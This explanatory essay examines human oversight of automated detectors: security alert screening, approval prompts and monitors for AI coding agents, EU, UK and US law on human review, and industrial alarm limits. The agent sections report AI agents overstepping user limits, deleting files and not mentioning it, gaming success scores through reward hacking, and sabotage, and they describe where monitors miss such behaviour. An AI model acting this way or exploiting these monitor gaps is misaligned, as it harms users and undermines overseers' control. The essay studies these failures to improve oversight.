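The remaining 217 alerts fit within the team's capacity of 288, and precision rises from 1.8% to 7.9%. Analysts can now open about 17 real attacks a day instead of the 5 they would reach by picking alerts at random. Even a screen that discarded two thirds of the real attacks would be an improvement for this team, because it would leave 6 in the queue and the analysts would have time to open them all.

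The gain depends on removing enough false alerts. With the 53% reduction that Ban and colleagues reported, 487 alerts would remain, and analysts picking from them at random would open about 10 of the 18 attacks.

The screen still hides 0.9 real attacks a day, or nearly 330 a year. According to Ndichu and colleagues, production filters are typically designed to lose less than 2% of true alerts. At exactly 2%, this screen would hide about 130 attacks a year. The eight analysts would have left far more attacks unread without the screen, but a team with enough staff to open every alert would find fewer attacks with it.

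Unlike a suppressed alert, an unread one stays in the queue, where an analyst investigating something else might come across it. Managers can also see from the queue's length that the team is understaffed. Once the screen has removed 800 alerts, the team appears to be keeping up.

### What an audit of suppressed alerts can show

One safeguard is to keep the suppressed alerts and have someone check a random sample. Conklin and colleagues require both in their design, because otherwise no one would check the decisions to hide alerts. The analysts have spare capacity for 71 reviews a day, so they could check 300 suppressed alerts in just over four days.

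Suppose the team finds no real attacks among the 300 suppressed alerts. If 1% of all suppressed alerts were real, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n cases contains no misses, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

But 1% of 800 suppressed alerts is eight of the 18 real attacks that reach the screen each day, so the audit can't distinguish a screen that keeps 95% of real attacks from one that keeps 56%. The screen in the example would pass this audit about 71% of the time while hiding 0.9 attacks a day.

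To rule out more than one hidden attack a day, the team would need to check about 2,400 suppressed alerts without finding a real attack. At ten minutes each, that is 400 hours of work, or 34 days of the team's spare capacity. The screen in the example would probably fail this larger audit, because the sample would contain 2.7 real attacks on average.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every real attack. Real attacks are even rarer among suppressed alerts than in the ordinary queue, so the auditor is especially likely to overlook one. If the auditor missed 30% of them, a clean sample of 300 would be compatible with about 11 hidden attacks a day instead of eight. Planting known attacks among the suppressed alerts would at least show how often the auditor misses them.

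If real attacks are more common among the alerts that the screen only narrowly rejected, a team could find more of them with the same effort by focusing its checks there. It should still sample some alerts that the screen rejected with confidence, because a serious blind spot would appear among those.

### When the detector and the screen share a blind spot

The estimate of 0.9 hidden attacks a day depends on the screen's 95% sensitivity, which the team has to measure on alerts that already have verdicts. Most of the real attacks among those alerts will have stood out. Suppose the screen keeps 98% of obvious attacks but only half of the subtle ones, which look like normal work. If 94% of the attacks in past verdicts were obvious, the screen will score 95% in testing. If 6 of the 18 real attacks in today's queue are subtle, it will discard 3.2 attacks a day instead of 0.9.

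The detector and the screen are likely to have similar weaknesses if they use the same logs or learned from the same verdicts. The screen only receives attacks that the detector has flagged, so the shared weaknesses cause further losses among attacks that barely cross the detector's threshold. An analyst might have recognised these attacks, but the screen removes them for much the same reason that the detector almost missed them.

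It also matters whether the screen discards attacks at random. If it discarded 5% of them at random, an intruder who tried twice would have only a 0.25% chance of getting past it both times, but an intruder using a technique it always discards would get past it every time. Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies of working alert filters report any defence against attackers who study a filter and design attacks that it will classify as harmless.

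A third model trained on the same data would probably have the same blind spot. An auditor may share it too, if the alert shows only the log entries that both models misjudged. The team would then have to learn of the attack from other evidence, such as a customer's complaint or a stolen file offered for sale.

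## What changes when the behaviour being watched is an AI agent's?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has usually given it a task and wants the result, whereas analysts on the example network have no reason to want a suspicious account to carry on. An alert about the agent interrupts the supervisor's work, and approving the flagged action is the quickest way to get back to it.

### Prompts before the action, flags after it

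People learn what an agent is doing in two main ways. An *approval prompt* pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or refuse its next action. A *monitor*, usually another language model, reads the record of the agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. The prompt appears before the action, in time to prevent harm, but it typically shows only that one step. A monitor can examine a whole session, though it may flag an action only after the harm is done.

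AI companies monitor the agents they use to write their own software. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises an analysis of this monitoring by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. A colleague may accept the agent's code before a risk score appears. That colleague also reads the agent's own description of the code, which makes the review less independent.

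Both methods are harder to use on an AI agent because it acts quickly and takes many actions. It can run hundreds of commands in one session, so a user who reads each one gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### How often users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, and a user may reject one just to change a detail.

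Like an override rate, an approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

Anthropic compared them with *auto mode*, in which a classifier (also a language model) decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

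| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. That increase comes from only six commands, too few for a precise estimate, but it gives little reason to expect an inattentive person to make up for the classifier's mistakes.

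The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the fall, although testers who got through that many prompts may have clicked through prompts more quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a developer working on a company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

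Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Effects that the prompt does not show

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Many reports had several causes. The user's review of approval requests contributed to 105, the model's mistakes to 168, and weaknesses in the software that runs the agent's commands to 218.

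In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The command line treats that symbol as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory. A user who saw the command in a prompt would have needed to notice the missing punctuation. Other commands, such as those that build a program, run code that the prompt doesn't display.

Of the 290 reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. Most agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so their own accounts would not have alerted anyone.

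Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether they did. They could apparently recognise damage once they saw it, so it may help to show them a command's effects rather than its text. But people who never notice damage don't report it, so the true share is probably lower. The reports also don't measure how often agents damage files, because people don't report commands that worked.

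Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, so the user can judge the files directly. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. This works for files, but a file system cannot recall a password the agent has already sent to someone else.

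### Harm spread over ordinary steps

An action that looks harmless by itself can also be harmful because of what came before it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the permission prompt doesn't show that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

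*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. The 80 volunteers, 20 per display, each received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated limits.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
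| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary in the last row might describe how the agent built the attachment from individual invoices and would now send it to the auditor, without indicating whether this broke the rules. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log alone, but plausible values ranged from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The experiment therefore supports giving people more than a short description, but is only weak evidence that the summary works better than the log alone.

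The summary did not help when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either display. Real agents presumably break their users' limits in far fewer than half of their requests, so reviewers at work may miss a larger share of the violations.

Reading the extra information takes time. At the median speeds, a user with 100 prompts would spend 27 minutes on short descriptions or 55 minutes on summaries. An organisation that wants well-informed approvals will probably have to ask for fewer of them.

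### Rules written in advance

An agent can ask users less often if they decide certain questions beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

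One group approved each action, and another had a model review each action. The third group wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when every action needed approval, and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. Once Yan included the time spent writing rules, the third group did not reliably save time either.

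Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically. A person who has written "ask me before spending money" may see the resulting prompt as proof that the safeguard is working and be less suspicious of the request. Yan's experiment can't confirm this explanation because the three designs differed in several ways.

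At four rules per person, 140 decisions imply 35 people in the third group, who would have faced 245 overreaching actions in total. About 60% of those actions went ahead. Taken at face value, Yan's differences then imply that about 40% went ahead when people approved each action and 46% under automatic review. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the people in this study did at least as well as the model. They each had only 18 decisions to make, about everyday matters such as email and purchases, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused.

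Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Practitioners said their decisions to approve an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Many understood the agent mainly through what they could see, and were less sure what it did with their data.

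Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who has clicked "approve" twenty times may be tired, and a tool that then stopped asking would give the agent permanent permission because of that fatigue. They also recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise an agent may treat "no" to one command as permission to seek the same result with another. These recommendations are based on interviews in which people described their own behaviour, and the researchers recruited some of them through professional contacts.

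### Attention as a limited budget

If reviewing one action leaves people with less attention for the next, asking them to review more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) explores this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity* using a simulation with no human reviewers, and assumes the effect of fatigue rather than measuring it.

In the simulation, a guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity, C. After that,

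chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

until it reaches a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Suppose ten of the 125 actions are dangerous. If the guard escalates 25 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, this reviewer catches all eight. If it escalates all 125, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer catches only about five. Escalating everything shows the reviewer two more dangerous actions but makes the reviewer less likely to catch the other eight.

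Turan's own test used much harder cases, of which 83 needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy let 22% through, compared with 39% for escalating everything.

These percentages are weak evidence about real teams, because Turan chose the capacity and the rate of decline. The labels were also one person's judgement. Three simulated reviewers who labelled the same actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When people disagree about which actions are dangerous, the best threshold depends on whose labels the guard uses.

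The experiments with people only partly fit the model. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, as the model predicts, but they caught only 17% near the beginning, so tiredness was not their main problem. Yan's participants saw fewer prompts under their own rules but still approved more overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough if people don't use the time saved to check.

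### False alarms from agent monitors

A monitor saves attention only if its flags are usually worth reading. One difficulty is telling *reward hacking*, in which an agent games the measure of its success, from an honest failure. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an agent check orders against delivery records and showed it a score for the share of orders marked complete. The agent could inflate the score by dropping difficult orders from the list, but it could also get a high score honestly and still record the wrong quantities.

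Kezendirane labelled 60 sessions by replaying them. The sessions included 14 attempts to game the score and 35 honest failures. Monitors then judged the same sessions under two sets of instructions. One set named two forbidden actions, and the other defined gaming by its effect on the score.

| Monitor | Gaming caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, forbidden actions named | 13 | 20 |
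| Small model, gaming defined by effect | 4 | 0 |
| More capable model, forbidden actions named | 6 | 1 |
| More capable model, gaming defined by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 |

New instructions made the small model raise fewer false alarms but miss more gaming, much as a higher threshold would. The more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was better at telling gaming sessions from the others, but there were too few gaming attempts to be sure how much better.

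The base rate matters here too. If only 1% of sessions involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, including those for honest successes, about 22% of Gemini's flags would be correct under the second set of instructions, compared with under 2% of the small model's flags under the first.

The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for the two known kinds of gaming. On 25 new sessions with an unfamiliar kind of gaming, Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the sessions. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A person who checked one of those explanations against the record would have found it false and might have dismissed a correct flag.

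Sometimes the record doesn't contain enough evidence for anyone to decide. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model looked for reward hacking using only the task, the agent's transcript and the reported result. The model missed 65% of the reward-hacking cases and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones, which is worse than chance. The transcript showed what the agent had tried to do, but not whether this had affected the score. A human reviewer would also need the scoring program and its logs.

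Other results are much better. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, assembled 10,919 agent transcripts, and its best monitor for reward hacking reached an AUC of 0.96. METR found some of its examples by having people read transcripts or by searching for keywords, which may have favoured cases that are visible in a transcript. Even a good monitor can create too much work. At a false positive rate of 5%, 600 harmless sessions would produce 30 false flags, which would take a full week to review for a team that can read 30 a week.

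Harm can also be spread over several sessions. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that a monitor judging one record at a time misses failures that are visible only when several are compared. People can still contribute. In an auditing exercise by Anthropic, a person who read the transcripts with the highest suspicion scores supplied the evidence needed to catch two saboteurs after automated review had been inconclusive.

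### Should software do the approving?

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans in August.

The case for this change rests on how people review commands in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before more of them got through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

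Automatic screening could also leave few enough actions for a person to review. Anthropic's classifier first runs a quick filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower check on whatever the filter blocked. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic published, the filter would block about 860 actions, nine of them dangerous. After the second check, about 48 would remain blocked, eight of them dangerous. If a person reviewed only those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if they had to review all 10,000.

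Auto mode may take away a check that worked for people who review every action carefully, and Anthropic concedes that for them it is "arguably a regression". The full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. A reviewer who missed only 5% of dangerous actions would let through less than a third as many.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could settle this in seconds, because it depends on what they meant rather than on what the command does. Automatic approval therefore excludes users from some of the decisions they are best placed to make.

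Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user may have seen few prompts and have attention to spare. But they may also have stopped following the session, and they won't be able to tell from the next command alone why the classifier kept blocking the agent.

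## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

A developer can generally let an AI agent run commands without approval, but organisations have less freedom when a machine's output decides someone's loan, benefits or medical treatment. The most detailed rules on reviewers come from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

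### The provider's duty and the deployer's

Article 14 of the Act tells providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
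- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The second item is the weakest, since Skitka's students still overlooked what their aid missed even after being taught about automation bias. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a provider could hardly comply with a paragraph in the manual that nobody acts on.

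Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 4%. The figure would stay at 20% if the two were always fooled by the same misleading pictures.

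The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act. The article does not mention the time reviewers need. A regulator could treat that time as part of "support", but an employer could also appoint a qualified person and give them far too many cases.

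None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of the deployer's duty to assign competent people.

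One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to show compliance. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A bank could therefore keep using a credit-scoring model from 2027 for years without having any duties to its reviewers under Article 26.

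### Which anomaly detectors are on the list

A provider can't take a system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. Classification depends on what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was published for consultation. The table combines examples from the draft with others from the Commission's *Essential Services*.

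| What the detector does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for a case handler to check for fraud | Yes | A flag can delay or suspend someone's benefits |
| Alerts a call-taker that a waiting emergency call may be life-threatening | Yes | It classifies the call |
| Detects abnormal operation at a critical water or power supplier | Yes, if it directly protects people or property from physical harm | It has a safety function |
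| Detects break-ins to the same supplier's computers | No, if cybersecurity is its only purpose | The Act separates cybersecurity from safety |
| Detects fraud in credit applications | No | The Act makes an exception for financial fraud |
| Checks whether a health-insurance claim is valid | No | Annex III covers the insurer's pricing and risk assessment, not its claims |

Most of the security tools described in earlier sections would therefore fall outside the list. Article 26 would give no new authority to the lead analyst who told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team could not shut down a customer's communications. However, a tool's coverage depends more on its purpose than on its technology. Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a supplier could bring its login detector within the Act by selling it to managers for staff appraisals.

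Annex III has no entry for monitors of coding agents or chat accounts. It covers some AI that police forces use, or that others use on their behalf. But the European Commission would not count a private firm as acting on behalf of the police if it acts on its own initiative or to meet a legal duty, and gives the example of accountants who screen for money laundering. A company that scans its own users' chats and sometimes calls the police seems to be in the same position.

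The list is hard to justify by consequences alone. A false fraud flag can delay a sickness benefit, but a wrong decision on an insurance claim can delay an operation.

Some listed systems can still qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers software that looks for departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the original judgement "without proper human review". In the draft, the European Commission interprets "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer should weigh what the first assessor considered as well as the software's output, and the software should give information about the discrepancy instead of only flagging it.

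### When the score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

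The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that a token review does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one organisation had calculated a score and another had acted on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank had made the decision.

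The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that calculated the score would owe the applicant no explanation, and she would have to seek one from a bank that didn't know how the score worked.

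The reasoning could extend to anomaly detectors. If a fraud-detection company scored bank customers, and the banks closed nearly every account with a high score, the company might legally count as making the decisions.

The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score is as ambiguous as a high override rate. A regulator would learn more from what the reviewers read and what they did when the score was wrong.

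### Passenger matches that a person must check

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to national units, which automatically compare it with databases and preset criteria to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that a person must review each positive match individually, "by non-automated means".

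A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but read it narrowly, limiting the powers it grants to what is strictly necessary (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches. Precision was therefore at most about 17%, close to that of the sepsis alerts. This figure is based on the reviewers' own verdicts, so the true precision would be higher if they wrongly cleared some genuine suspects. It also doesn't show how many suspects the system failed to flag.

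*A Directive altered beyond recognition* reports that the Court requires member states to set clear and precise "objective review criteria" for verifying a match. Afterwards, the people affected must be able to decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether to go to court. The Court also tells authorities to prefer the reviewer's result to the machine's where appropriate. This goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a person may have to ask for human intervention after the decision.

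The Court also barred self-learning AI from the scheme, as EU Reporter noted. The ban covers systems that can change their own assessment criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. Feedback from analysts makes that condition harder to apply. Google's security detector retrains every day on analysts' verdicts, so people influence each new version, but analysts don't review the new weights when they close a ticket. Google's detector isn't used on passenger data, but a border agency that wanted a similar one would have to determine whether such feedback counts as human intervention or review.

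Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court never said how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. Even perfect reviewers can't remove all the harm, because they have to examine harmless passengers' travel records to clear them. If the checks flagged 5,000 people out of a million and five in six were false matches, officials would examine the records of about 4,170 harmless passengers.

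### British and American versions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

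British law therefore puts into statute a test that the EU authorities had set out in guidelines, but failing it has milder consequences in the UK. In the EU, a significant decision without real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows such a decision if the organisation tells people about it and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

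In Britain, a bank whose staff approve every fraud flag without checking it and close the accounts could admit that the process is automated and offer a proper review to customers who complain. That might be more honest than pretending that the staff made the decisions, but it doesn't help customers who never complain.

Arizona has taken the opposite approach to one kind of decision about the insurance claims that the EU leaves off its high-risk list. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes HB 2175, a state law that took effect in July 2026. Before a health plan refuses a claim or an advance authorisation as medically unnecessary, a medical director must individually review the denial and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Software may still collect the data, apply rules and recommend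 an outcome.

The requirement covers only refusals, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, since a wrongly refused claim may leave a patient without treatment, whereas the insurer loses money on a wrong approval. It also seems to rule out a practice Knight describes at large plans, at least for these denials, in which reviewers concentrate on complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch. Knight's article comes from a vendor with an interest in the problem and gives no count of how many plans work this way.

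Individual review takes a lot of staff time. An insurer with 1,000 such denials a day would need about 21 medical directors if each denial took ten minutes and each director worked eight hours. With three directors, each denial would get about 86 seconds, and somebody would have to decide whether that was long enough for independent judgement.

### Does a required reviewer protect anyone?

Legislators and courts treat human review as protection for the individual, because a person may notice the machine's errors or information it lacked. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot perform the role the policies give them, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and overrule good advice. Worse, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency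 can adopt a doubtful algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each case.

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which fits Green's first objection well. The passenger checks fit it less well, because reviewers there rejected at least five flags in six, so they were plainly not approving whatever the machine sent them. They had good reason to expect false matches and could presumably check many of them against other records, though they may also have cleared some genuine suspects.

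Green's second objection is harder to answer in the passenger case. The Court reasoned that the scheme's suitability depended essentially on the human check working properly. Without that check, a system that produced at least five false matches for every true one would have been much harder to defend. A supporter would call the system a rough first filter that makes sense because someone checks the results. But for his objection to fail, the check has to work on true matches as well as false ones, and the error figure before the Court covered only false matches.

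In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone. They absorb the blame for an accident as the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, but a light in the control room had gone out when the plant signalled a valve to close, even though the valve was stuck open.

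A log with a reviewer's name can serve the same purpose. Knight describes systems that record a name and a timestamp for people who had neither the time nor the context to test the recommendation. The AI Act offers some protection, because Articles 14 and 26 put the duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the employee who oversees the system. An employer could still dismiss that employee after a bad decision, and complete training records would make that easier.

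Defenders of human oversight reply that an organisation can test whether oversight works and fund what it needs. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to test it. A checklist costs less than an experiment with real overseers, but an arrangement that catches no errors may still pass. The experiment gives better evidence, though it may need repeating when the system or the workplace changes.

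The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions in 2025. It accepts much of the criticism and calls common assumptions about what overseers can do too optimistic, but still considers oversight worthwhile if organisations give overseers real means to understand the system and intervene. An article for privacy professionals, IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes a similar complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

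Green also wants evidence, so the disagreement is partly about when an organisation must produce it and what happens if the results are bad. He would require a government agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show that its reviewers can do what it claims they can, and submit both arguments to public scrutiny before adopting the system. If trained reviewers with enough time still accepted most of the wrong flags, the agency could not use the system. Article 14 could lead to the same result, since people would not be overseeing the system "effectively". But until the missing standards are published, there is no agreed pass mark, and a provider could respond to a poor result by rewriting the warning about automation bias.

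## Which designs give the reviewer real control?

Regulators have not yet agreed on a threshold for adequate human oversight of AI, but refineries and chemical plants have used numerical limits on alarms for years. The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). According to EEMUA, alarm system users wrote the guide with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and it first appeared in 1999. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes a similar American standard, ISA-18.2.

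### Alarms that require a response

*Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) cites ISA's definition of an alarm as a sound or light that notifies the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By this definition, a message that requires no response from the operator is not an alarm, however unusual the event. Most anomaly detectors instead alert the operator when a case is unusual enough, and leave them to find out whether anything needs doing.

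HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. An engineer choosing the threshold therefore has to allow for the time the response takes. Suppose a tank is filling by 1% a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to find the right valve and close it. The alarm has to sound by the time the tank is 90% full, even if 90% is an ordinary level. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because on some days the tank would have stopped filling at 92%.

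IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits that the EEMUA guide, the ISA standard and its international equivalent set for large plants with a central control room:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
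| Share of time in an *alarm flood* (more than ten alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The first limit is based on an operator taking about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant recover. Only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. The IChemE Safety Centre says companies in several industries have found these measures useful, but it cites no experiment for the exact figures and tells other industries to adjust them.

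By this standard, the example network was badly overloaded. Its eight analysts work six hours each, so two can be on duty at all times. With 1,018 alerts a day, each analyst on duty would receive about 3.5 every ten minutes. The second model screens out most of the false alerts and reduces that to 0.75.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had been overloaded with alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's investigation found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. At ten minutes each, handling those alarms would take about 46 hours of work.

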